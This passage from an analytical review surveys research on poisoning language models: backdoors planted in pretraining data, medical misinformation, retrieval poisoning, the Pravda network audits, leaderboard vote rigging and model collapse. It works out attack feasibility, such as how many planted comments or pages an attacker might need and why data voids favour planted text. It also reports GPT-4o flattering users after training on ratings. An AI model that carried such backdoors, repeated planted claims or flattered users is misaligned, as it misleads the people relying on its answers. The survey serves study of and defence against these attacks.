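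Larger models therefore kept more of the backdoor in this experiment, while in Graf and colleagues' experiment they kept less of the planted preference. A developer can't assume that either scale or clean training will remove poison. Both experiments support premise 4 of the argument against reliability, that false content changes answers once it gets in. The size of the change, however, depends heavily on what someone planted.

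### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which false answers could injure people. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public pretraining corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to repeat medical errors. The attacks concentrated on selected medical topics, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system.

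Because of this concentration, 0.001% of a corpus can be a large share of the text on one topic. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, and only four million of them are in passages about a certain drug. Adding one million tokens of false text about the drug, or 0.001% of the corpus, would make a fifth of the text about it false. The example is hypothetical, but the paper's supplementary figures show that the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common.

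Planted claims can also do more harm than honest mistakes, which are often split among many wrong answers. An attacker can repeat the same wrong dose for a drug in every document they plant, and if little genuine text about that drug exists, the false dose may appear more often than the true one.

Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from research articles and abstracts, which have usually gone through some review. These sources should outweigh a modest amount of planted text about a common condition, but they offer much less protection for a drug they rarely mention.

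### Would 250 planted comments be enough?

Graf and colleagues connect their inclusion rate to the result by Souly and colleagues. To get 250 documents into a corpus at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider even a million pages feasible with automated posting. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts at the 4% rate. If these figures are right, one determined person could carry out an attack.

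But the 250 documents contained gibberish, while the 0.13% figure is based on comments written as fluent questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues note that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish, so a much smaller share of it could end up in the training data.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. If a developer rewrote the whole corpus this way, the attacker would have to try over 15 million random pages to end up with 250 poisoned ones. But claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence.

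The documents in the gibberish experiment were also much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the total amount of text matters more when the documents are this short.

Planting beliefs is therefore more promising for an attacker than planting gibberish, but there is no evidence that 250 comments would be enough. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the 4% rate, an attacker would need around 260,000 successful posts to get that many into a corpus, before any loss from rewriting. In the experiment, that dose shifted the tuned model's preference by only 2.3 points. A real corpus might also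 be many times larger, and nobody has tested whether the same number of claims would still have an effect.

The table compares the experiments at similar doses, converted into tokens.

| Experiment | Largest model tested (parameters) | Planted text | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at every size; not tested after training as an assistant |
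| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 million tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | Persisted after training as an assistant |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | About 520,000 tokens | Preference for one name | 11.2 points before tuning, 2.3 after |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 500,000 tokens | Attacker's command after a rare trigger | 1.4% of test requests after training as an agent |

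About half a million tokens were enough for a reliable gibberish backdoor but only slightly affected the more useful behaviours after later training. The comparison is rough because the models, corpora and kinds of later training all differ. The figure from Hu and colleagues also comes from a single training run with 2,500 planted documents. They got a slightly lower success rate at 20 times that dose, which they attribute to noise.

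The evidence so far does not show that a few thousand comments could plant a lasting and useful backdoor in a commercial chatbot. As Zhang and colleagues point out, though, anyone can also publish a billion tokens of text on their own website. That text would face the same kinds of filters, but the attacker would not have to keep each message short or get it past another site's moderators.

### Evidence from models in use

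All the pretraining experiments above used models that researchers had trained themselves. Most commercial models are larger, are pretrained on far more text and go through more elaborate training afterwards. In the closest test on a commercial model, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They uploaded the poisoned examples directly, so the test does not show that content from an open website could have planted the same backdoors.

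Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched two image datasets for sites that had changed owners and now showed different pictures. They found no match in one dataset and only a domain reseller that returned advertisements in the other. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, but they had not searched Wikipedia snapshots or comment sections for planted text.

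Such attacks could easily go unnoticed, because a backdoor stays hidden unless somebody uses the trigger, and a planted belief looks like any other mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end. Because the developers would know the triggers, they could measure how much of the poisoning persists in a full-sized model without waiting for a real attack.

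## Poisoning the pages an AI system reads when it answers

Someone who plants text for a pretraining corpus may wait a year or more for a model trained on it. With retrieval, a single false page can change answers almost at once, but only while it stays online and in the search index.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, points out that developers can also block a whole website from the search, though this doesn't affect text a model has already learned from.

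The number of answers a poisoned page can affect depends on how long it stays up and how often people ask about its subject. If people ask 50 questions a day about its subject and the page stays up for two days, it can affect at most 100 answers. If an editor removes it after five minutes, it will probably affect none.

### Two conditions for success

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the technical name for answering from retrieved text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must return the text, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it.

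In the systems studied, software converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. This selects texts for their relevance, not their truth, so the model has to judge whether they are true. In earlier tests, models often accepted whatever facts they were given.

The chance that an attack works is the product of two chances:

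success = chance that the search returns the text × chance that the model believes it once returned

A false page is less likely to succeed on a subject with many good sources, because they take up places in the search results and contradict the false page if it appears. In an invented example, a false page on a subject that hundreds of good pages cover might have a 2% chance of appearing in the results and, if it does, a 10% chance of making the model repeat its claim, so it succeeds 0.2% of the time. On a subject that almost nobody has written about, those chances might be 80% and 50%, so the page succeeds 40% of the time, or 200 times as often.

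Researchers call a subject with few good sources a data void. One can exist within a well-covered subject. Thousands of journalists have written about the war in Ukraine, but none will have written about an invented theft by an invented official until the rumour spreads far enough for someone to check it.

### Attacks in the laboratory

PoisonedRAG was an early demonstration that such an attack needs little text. In one test, Zou and colleagues used the Natural Questions set and a collection of 2,681,468 texts. For each question they targeted, they added five texts supporting a chosen wrong answer. The system gave that answer to 97% of the targeted questions, even though the simulated attacker could not see the collection, query the model or find out which search software the system used. Five earlier attack methods each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions. Rephrasing the input and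 screening for unusual text did not stop the attack.

Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but they could be all the model read from it, because by default it read only five passages per question. A larger collection helps only if it contains better matches for the question than the planted texts.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. This made the attack harder because the model could also read genuine passages that contradicted the planted one. The paper still reports that its attack outperformed earlier ones.

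In both experiments, the attackers could put texts straight into the collection. On the open web, a search engine would have to find their page and rank it above established sites, and on Wikipedia their edit would have to stay up. The models that Zou and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are also old now. Tests of chatbots connected to live search are messier but closer to what users see.

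### Two audits of the Pravda network

Most of these tests concern the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. It is separate from Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the network kept publishing. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages.

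Outsiders can't add to these sites, but the sites' content gets into some open-contribution knowledge bases. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the sites in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes on X, as well as in chatbot answers.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network's real audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers.

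Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and got a rate of 5%, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 6, 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10, without individual results | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
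| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 questions, each asked 8 times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Two thirds of its prompts therefore encouraged a false answer. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots gave an explanation, although there had been no ban. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no answer.

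The wording of NewsGuard's questions can't explain all of the results. When it asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots said yes and cited Pravda articles.

The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. But NewsGuard's published rules put clear refutations in a separate category, so the objection seems to apply only to answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts is stronger, because nobody can repeat the audit without them.

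The companies may also have already fixed some of the answers, since five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for nearly seven weeks.

The studies' figures for how often Pravda pages turned up are much closer. Three of Alyukov and colleagues' questions were about famous claims that news organizations had already debunked, and none of the answers to these linked to Pravda. Without those three questions, the rate of Pravda links rises from 8% to 10.6%, close to NewsGuard's 12%.

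Both samples are effectively smaller than they look. In the later study, three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so asking each question eight times added little information. The sample is closer to 52 cases (13 questions for each of four chatbots) than to 416.

### Manipulation or missing information

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the links reflect data voids rather than successful grooming. If the network had groomed the models, they reason, Pravda links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead they found none in 96 answers to the general questions, 14 in 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 in 160 answers to questions about details that only Pravda sites had reported.

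This is good evidence that the network had not shifted the models' general view of the war, which it might have done if it had reached them through training. It is much weaker evidence against manipulation through retrieval. A planted page is most likely to reach an answer when the search finds little else, so a successful retrieval attack would produce the same pattern.

Alyukov and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites translate everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting data voids deliberately.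 The two accounts can both be true, because the lack of good sources explains how a page got into an answer, while manipulation may explain why the page exists.

Most of the false answers in the later study also need another explanation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never linked to a Pravda site, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. According to Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, Grok gave six of the 34 Pravda links and ChatGPT none, which leaves 28 for Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites or made up its answers. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were inventing things, because several made the same mistake on the same question, but they can't rule it out.

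NewsGuard's figures also don't show how many false answers came from Pravda pages. Fifty-six answers contained Pravda links, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. Pravda articles are copies, so a chatbot can pick up the same story from a Russian state outlet, which is why NewsGuard argues that blocking the network's sites would not solve the problem.

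### What the network's owners intend

Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on intent. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) treats the network as one of four leading cases of data poisoning. NewsGuard says it has "confirmed" the aim, while members of the American Sunlight Project refer only to a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

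The evidence that the sites were meant to influence AI systems is circumstantial. They publish enormous amounts but have almost no human readers. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told an audience there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that somebody in Moscow had the idea, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it. The sites might also exist to impress whoever pays for them. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

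The network's pages have also begun to reach the archives that developers use for training. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Models don't necessarily learn from every page in the archive. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation by the end of 2023, and DFRLab could not get a large Llama model, trained on data up to that point, to reproduce any of them.

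### Later tests

Later results vary as much as the first two. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had used as false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). But when NewsGuard tested five claims from the Pravda network in January 2026, chatbots repeated them in half the cases, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*.

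The rise from 33% to 50%, which Pplware presents as a sign that the problem is getting worse, is weak evidence of a trend because the test used only five claims. Each claim accounts for a fifth of the result, so a single well-chosen rumour could change it a lot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), also based on tests in January, found that 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims about topics in the news just over 28% of the time.

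Others have counted only links to the Pravda network. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots named the network as a source in two of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, about 7%, which is close to the 8% in the Harvard study.

In at least one case, a chatbot's answer depended on the language of the question. Nordic journalists asked Copilot about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Pplware reports that when France 24 repeated the test, Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. This fits the data-void explanation, because smaller languages have fewer fact-checks to find. However, one would expect a story about a Dane to be checked in Denmark first, so Copilot may also be worse at weighing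 evidence in Danish.

These tests don't measure how often ordinary users get such answers, because they all use questions about known falsehoods. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It starts with the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, uses Google search data to estimate how much of that use concerns Ukraine, converts visits into answers, and then estimates how many of those answers are Russian-influenced. An error at any step carries through to the total, and the first step is already unreliable because it treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as a number of monthly visits. The estimate may be right to within a factor of ten, but it is too uncertain to show whether exposure is rising.

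### Jokes and planted pages

A page can mislead an AI system even if its author wasn't thinking about AI. In May 2024, soon after Google began putting AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, one recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Another summary recommended eating a small rock every day, advice that came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

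Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and called the question a data void. Google then limited its use of satire, and of user-written posts where they could give misleading advice. It also tried to stop summaries from appearing for nonsensical questions. These changes address both conditions by keeping some pages away from the model and stopping it from answering some questions.

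People still planted pages on purpose. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google told him that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam.

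Germain's question was an almost complete data void, so his success is weak evidence that the method would work on well-covered subjects. But many commercially important questions have almost as little coverage. Few independent sources compare the plumbers in a small town or review a new dietary supplement, and the sellers have a reason to publish that material themselves.

Wikipedia is attractive for the same purpose because search engines and readers already trust it. In September 2026, Sage Ross of Wiki Education told a panel that AI lets people who want to promote something imitate Wikipedia's neutral style effortlessly and on a larger scale. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he added that chatbots pick up new edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets.

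Ross spoke from experience and gave no measurements in that account, but his remark fits Magnus's first test, in which corrections were slower on less prominent articles. An obscure article used to be a poor place for an advertisement because hardly anyone read it. Now its text can appear in the answer whenever someone asks a chatbot about the company, and there may be few other sources to contradict it. An edit can reach customers this way even if it is removed before the next snapshot.

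### Votes and ratings

Votes are also contributions from strangers, and they can affect what an AI system reads even though they add no text. Reddit and Stack Overflow can show the highest-rated replies first, so someone with enough accounts can push a false reply to the top, where a person or a search tool is more likely to find it.

Votes also rank the AI systems themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between anonymous models, and the site turns their choices into scores, much like chess ratings. A high rank is valuable publicity for a company. Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop visitors from voting for a favourite.

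Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that this protection is weak. They were more than 95% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation of the site, an attacker who recognized the target model and always voted for it could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes.

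Finding enough opportunities to vote is harder. With more than 190 models on the site, only about 1% of comparisons involve any particular one, so an attacker would have to go through some 10,000 comparisons to cast 100 votes on it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in comparisons between other models, because its rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

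Both studies used simulations, so they don't show that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who already limited how fast people could vote and screened out bots. The developers were also adding logins and more bot tests. These measures make an attack more expensive, but a few hundred votes might still be cheap for a company with a product to promote.

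Ratings can also change a model directly when developers train on them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this weakened the part that had kept flattery in check. It began to withdraw the update three days after release. Honest ratings can cause this problem because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI did not blame an attacker.

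## What model collapse is and how it happens

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the damage that results when models learn from answers generated by models, but they disagree about what counts as damage. Premise 5 of the argument against reliability concerns this kind of training. It differs from OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on users' ratings, in which the model learned from people's reactions to its answers.

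### Eight definitions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use. Depending on the definition, a series of models has collapsed if:

- error on real data rises catastrophically (papers often don't say how much that is);
- error on real data rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- error on real data keeps growing without limit from one generation to the next;
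- the variety of the output shrinks towards zero;
- extra training data no longer improves the model at the expected rate;
- whole groups of data disappear or blur into each other;
- rare cases disappear;
- the models produce things unlike anything in the real data.

Rare cases contribute little to a model's average error on real data, so the model can lose most of them while that error hardly changes. Someone who asks an AI system about an obscure subject would still notice, because the model would give no answer or a fabricated one.

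An experiment on images shows how much the choice of definition matters. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained StyleGAN2, which generates pictures of faces, and kept adding its own pictures to the training set. By the fifth round, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images had doubled. Then it levelled off. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the error had risen. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues from the same graph that the model had not collapsed, because the error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer also co-wrote that paper, so *Position* does not come from a neutral party.)

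None of the eight definitions involves an attacker, which separates model collapse from data poisoning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes it from two phenomena with similar names. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses old skills while learning new tasks, even if people wrote all the training examples. Neural collapse is a tidy geometric pattern that appears late in the training of image classifiers and similar models, and it is often beneficial.

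### A bell curve that narrows

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simple model whose behavior we can calculate, such as one that only describes the heights of adults with a bell curve. This model needs two numbers, the average height and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. In this example, the true average is 170 cm and the true variance is 100 cm², so the standard deviation is 10 cm.

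1. Draw 100 heights at random from the curve.
2. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and variance that make those 100 heights most probable. For a bell curve, these are simply the average and variance of the sample.
3. Discard the old curve and the old heights, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and repeat.

The new variance tends to be slightly too small. The sample's own average sits in the middle of the sample, so the heights lie closer to it than to the true average. For samples of size *n*, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* on average in each generation:

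expected variance after *k* generations = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually wide curves pull up the average.

The standard correction for this is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when computing the variance, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. But in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) use this correction and prove that the variance still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but losses outweigh gains of the same percentage. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original. After 100 generations, the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few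 runs with very wide curves keep the average unchanged.

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from that of the curve it was drawn from. Without the correction, the curve eventually shrinks to a single height. On average, that height is as far from 170 cm as the height of a person picked at random.

Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million heights per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value, instead of 100. This kind of sampling error is therefore a weak reason to expect a model trained on billions of documents to lose its overall variety within a few generations.

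### A rare subject that disappears

Rare subjects are lost much more easily than overall variety. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in a collection is about a certain village, and a model writes new sentences by copying the proportions in its training sample. If the sample is 1,000 sentences drawn at random, the chance that none is about the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the model never writes about the village, and a later model trained only on its output can't bring the village back.

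If the village survives the first generation, it faces a similar risk of disappearing in the next. The chance that it is gone is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

Items that appear more often in the original data tend to last longer. Suresh and colleagues prove that an item with *m* appearances is still present after *k* generations with probability at least 1 − *e*^(−*m*/*k*). Over 100 generations, this guarantees a word with 1,000 appearances a survival chance of more than 99.99%, but a word that appears once only about 1%.

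Real language models don't copy proportions this exactly. They give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so a lost word or phrase can reappear, though a lost fact, such as a birthday, is less likely to. The calculation also assumes that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, as many of the early studies do. In practice, the original sentences about the village may well still be online when the next developer collects data.

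### Three sources of error

The best-known account of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024). It defines model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of the next generation, which then learns a distorted picture of reality. In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases. In the late stage, their output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

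They attribute the process to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite sampling. It causes the losses in both examples above and would disappear if samples were infinitely large.

The second is limited model capacity. If you fit a single bell curve to the heights of the parents and toddlers at a playground, the curve peaks at a height that almost nobody there has. More data won't help, since one bell curve can't have two peaks. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because later models can copy a single bell curve perfectly.

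The third is imperfect training. The training procedure may favour certain solutions or reward the wrong thing, so that a model misses the best fit even with unlimited data and capacity.

These errors can also make each other worse. Shumailov and colleagues describe a model that overfits its data and gives a high probability to things that never occurred. It then generates them, and the next model is trained on them as ordinary examples. More capable models can reduce the noise from sampling, but they can also fit that noise more closely.

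### The experiment in Nature

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They continued to generation 9 and ran each experiment five times.

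In one condition, later generations trained on no original text, and perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose from 20 to 28. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 34 for the model trained on real text, without explaining the discrepancy.) In the other condition, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But this condition used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference between the two.

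The paper's sample outputs are more dramatic than its averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote about Revival architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Generation 0 also dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century, so the model was making factual errors before any training on machine-written text.

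The output often contained repeated phrases. The team penalized repetition to test whether it was causing the decline. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition does not seem to be the cause.

Over the generations, the models wrote more text that the first model would have given a high probability, and also some that it would almost never have written. Schaeffer and colleagues question whether this is collapse. They note that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. By their reading, the models had collapsed if collapse means producing text unlike the real data, but not if it means ever-growing error or the loss of rare cases.

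Two features of the setup affected the result in opposite directions. Every generation wrote its text as a continuation of real Wikipedia passages, which kept the models closer to human writing than they would otherwise have been. But the team generated the text with beam search, which keeps only the five most probable continuations at each step. This removed less probable wording from the training data faster than random sampling would have, and probably caused at least some of the narrowing.

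Both founding experiments used models that are now small and old. OPT-125m came out in 2022 and has 125 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and StyleGAN2 is older. The experiments show that the loop can do harm, but they are a poor guide to how quickly it would affect a current commercial model. Shumailov told Science News, in *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, that collapse is unlikely to reach ordinary users because companies watch closely for changes in their data and would notice. He was more worried about people who build models on a smaller scale.

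### What models lose first

Several studies from 2026 used newer models and looked at what degrades before the text turns into nonsense.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared model collapse to the way languages change as each generation learns them from the last. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model.

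The team tracked 50 kinds of sentence construction in LLaMA-2's output and found that the rare ones lost variety fastest. By generation 10, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. Rarer irregular verbs also became regular sooner. The models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung" by generation 3, but mostly kept "went" until the end.

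Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score improved from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. A developer who stopped after three rounds might have concluded that training on model output was good for the model. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that such an improvement can last in a simplified kind of network, where repeated training on generated data can settle into a well-structured dataset.

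The team also measured how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. This slope dropped from 1.07 to 0.82, a result that is harder to interpret. The paper treats the drop as a sign of narrowing, but a shallower slope normally means that common words dominate less.

The range of meanings in a model's answers can also narrow before the text becomes visibly repetitive, according to Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) in *SIGMA*. They trained 50 generations of models, each on a mixture of real technical text and the previous model's output. They then converted the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into lists of 384 numbers that represent meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread.

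When every generation started again from the original model, the spread fell by about a third per dimension on average. When each generation continued from the previous model, it fell by about 98%, mostly after about generation 20. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores, −151 and −1,537.) A model that carries over its internal numbers keeps the earlier damage and also trains on the narrower data. A second, more cautious measure in the same paper barely changed in the run with the 98% loss. Gu and colleagues designed it as a worst-case bound and expected it to miss early narrowing, but the disagreement means that the size of the loss depends a lot on how it is measured.

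Stereotypes may also grow stronger. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. After each round, they compared how accurately it identified men's and women's professions.

In one setup, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and each round built on the previous model. The gender gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model increasingly linked nurses with women and professors with men, exaggerating patterns already present in the human text.

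In another setup, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three real examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. The smaller gap did not mean the model had recovered, because by then its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, had dropped from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before standard measures of performance decline. The first round supports this, because the gap rose in both setups while MMLU fell by less than two points. Later rounds fit the claim less well, since MMLU fell steadily in both. They also cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first setup. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable, so the improvement does not mean the model got better at predicting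 human writing.

These studies mostly measured style, variety and bias. The drop in MMLU is the closest any of them came to measuring lost knowledge, and it occurred in a very small model trained only on short biographies.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fast collapses in published experiments may come from the software that generates the text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that lets researchers reproduce a run exactly.

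Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a problem with how vLLM, a common program for running language models, uses random seeds. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers. A token that gets a very small number at the fifth step is then picked at that step in many unrelated texts.

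Training on those texts makes the token favored by chance more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the sampler assigns that token the same small random number at the same step and picks it even more often. After a few generations, one phrase can appear in every text.

To test this, Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the results, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They repeated this for three generations and changed only how they set the seeds. The table shows the number of different four-word sequences in the final texts as a share of all their four-word sequences. Every run started at 98% or higher.

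| Random numbers across prompts | Random numbers across generations | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Repeated | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Shared | New each time | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Separate | Repeated | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Separate | New each time | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Variety collapsed only when the prompts shared numbers and every generation reused them. Under these conditions, seven models from five families quickly lost variety, ending between 4.5% and 38%. All seven stayed at 98% or above when the prompts used separate, new numbers.

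The damage remained when each prompt had its own seed. Liu and Han made this change with StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations of repeated random numbers, and the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts.

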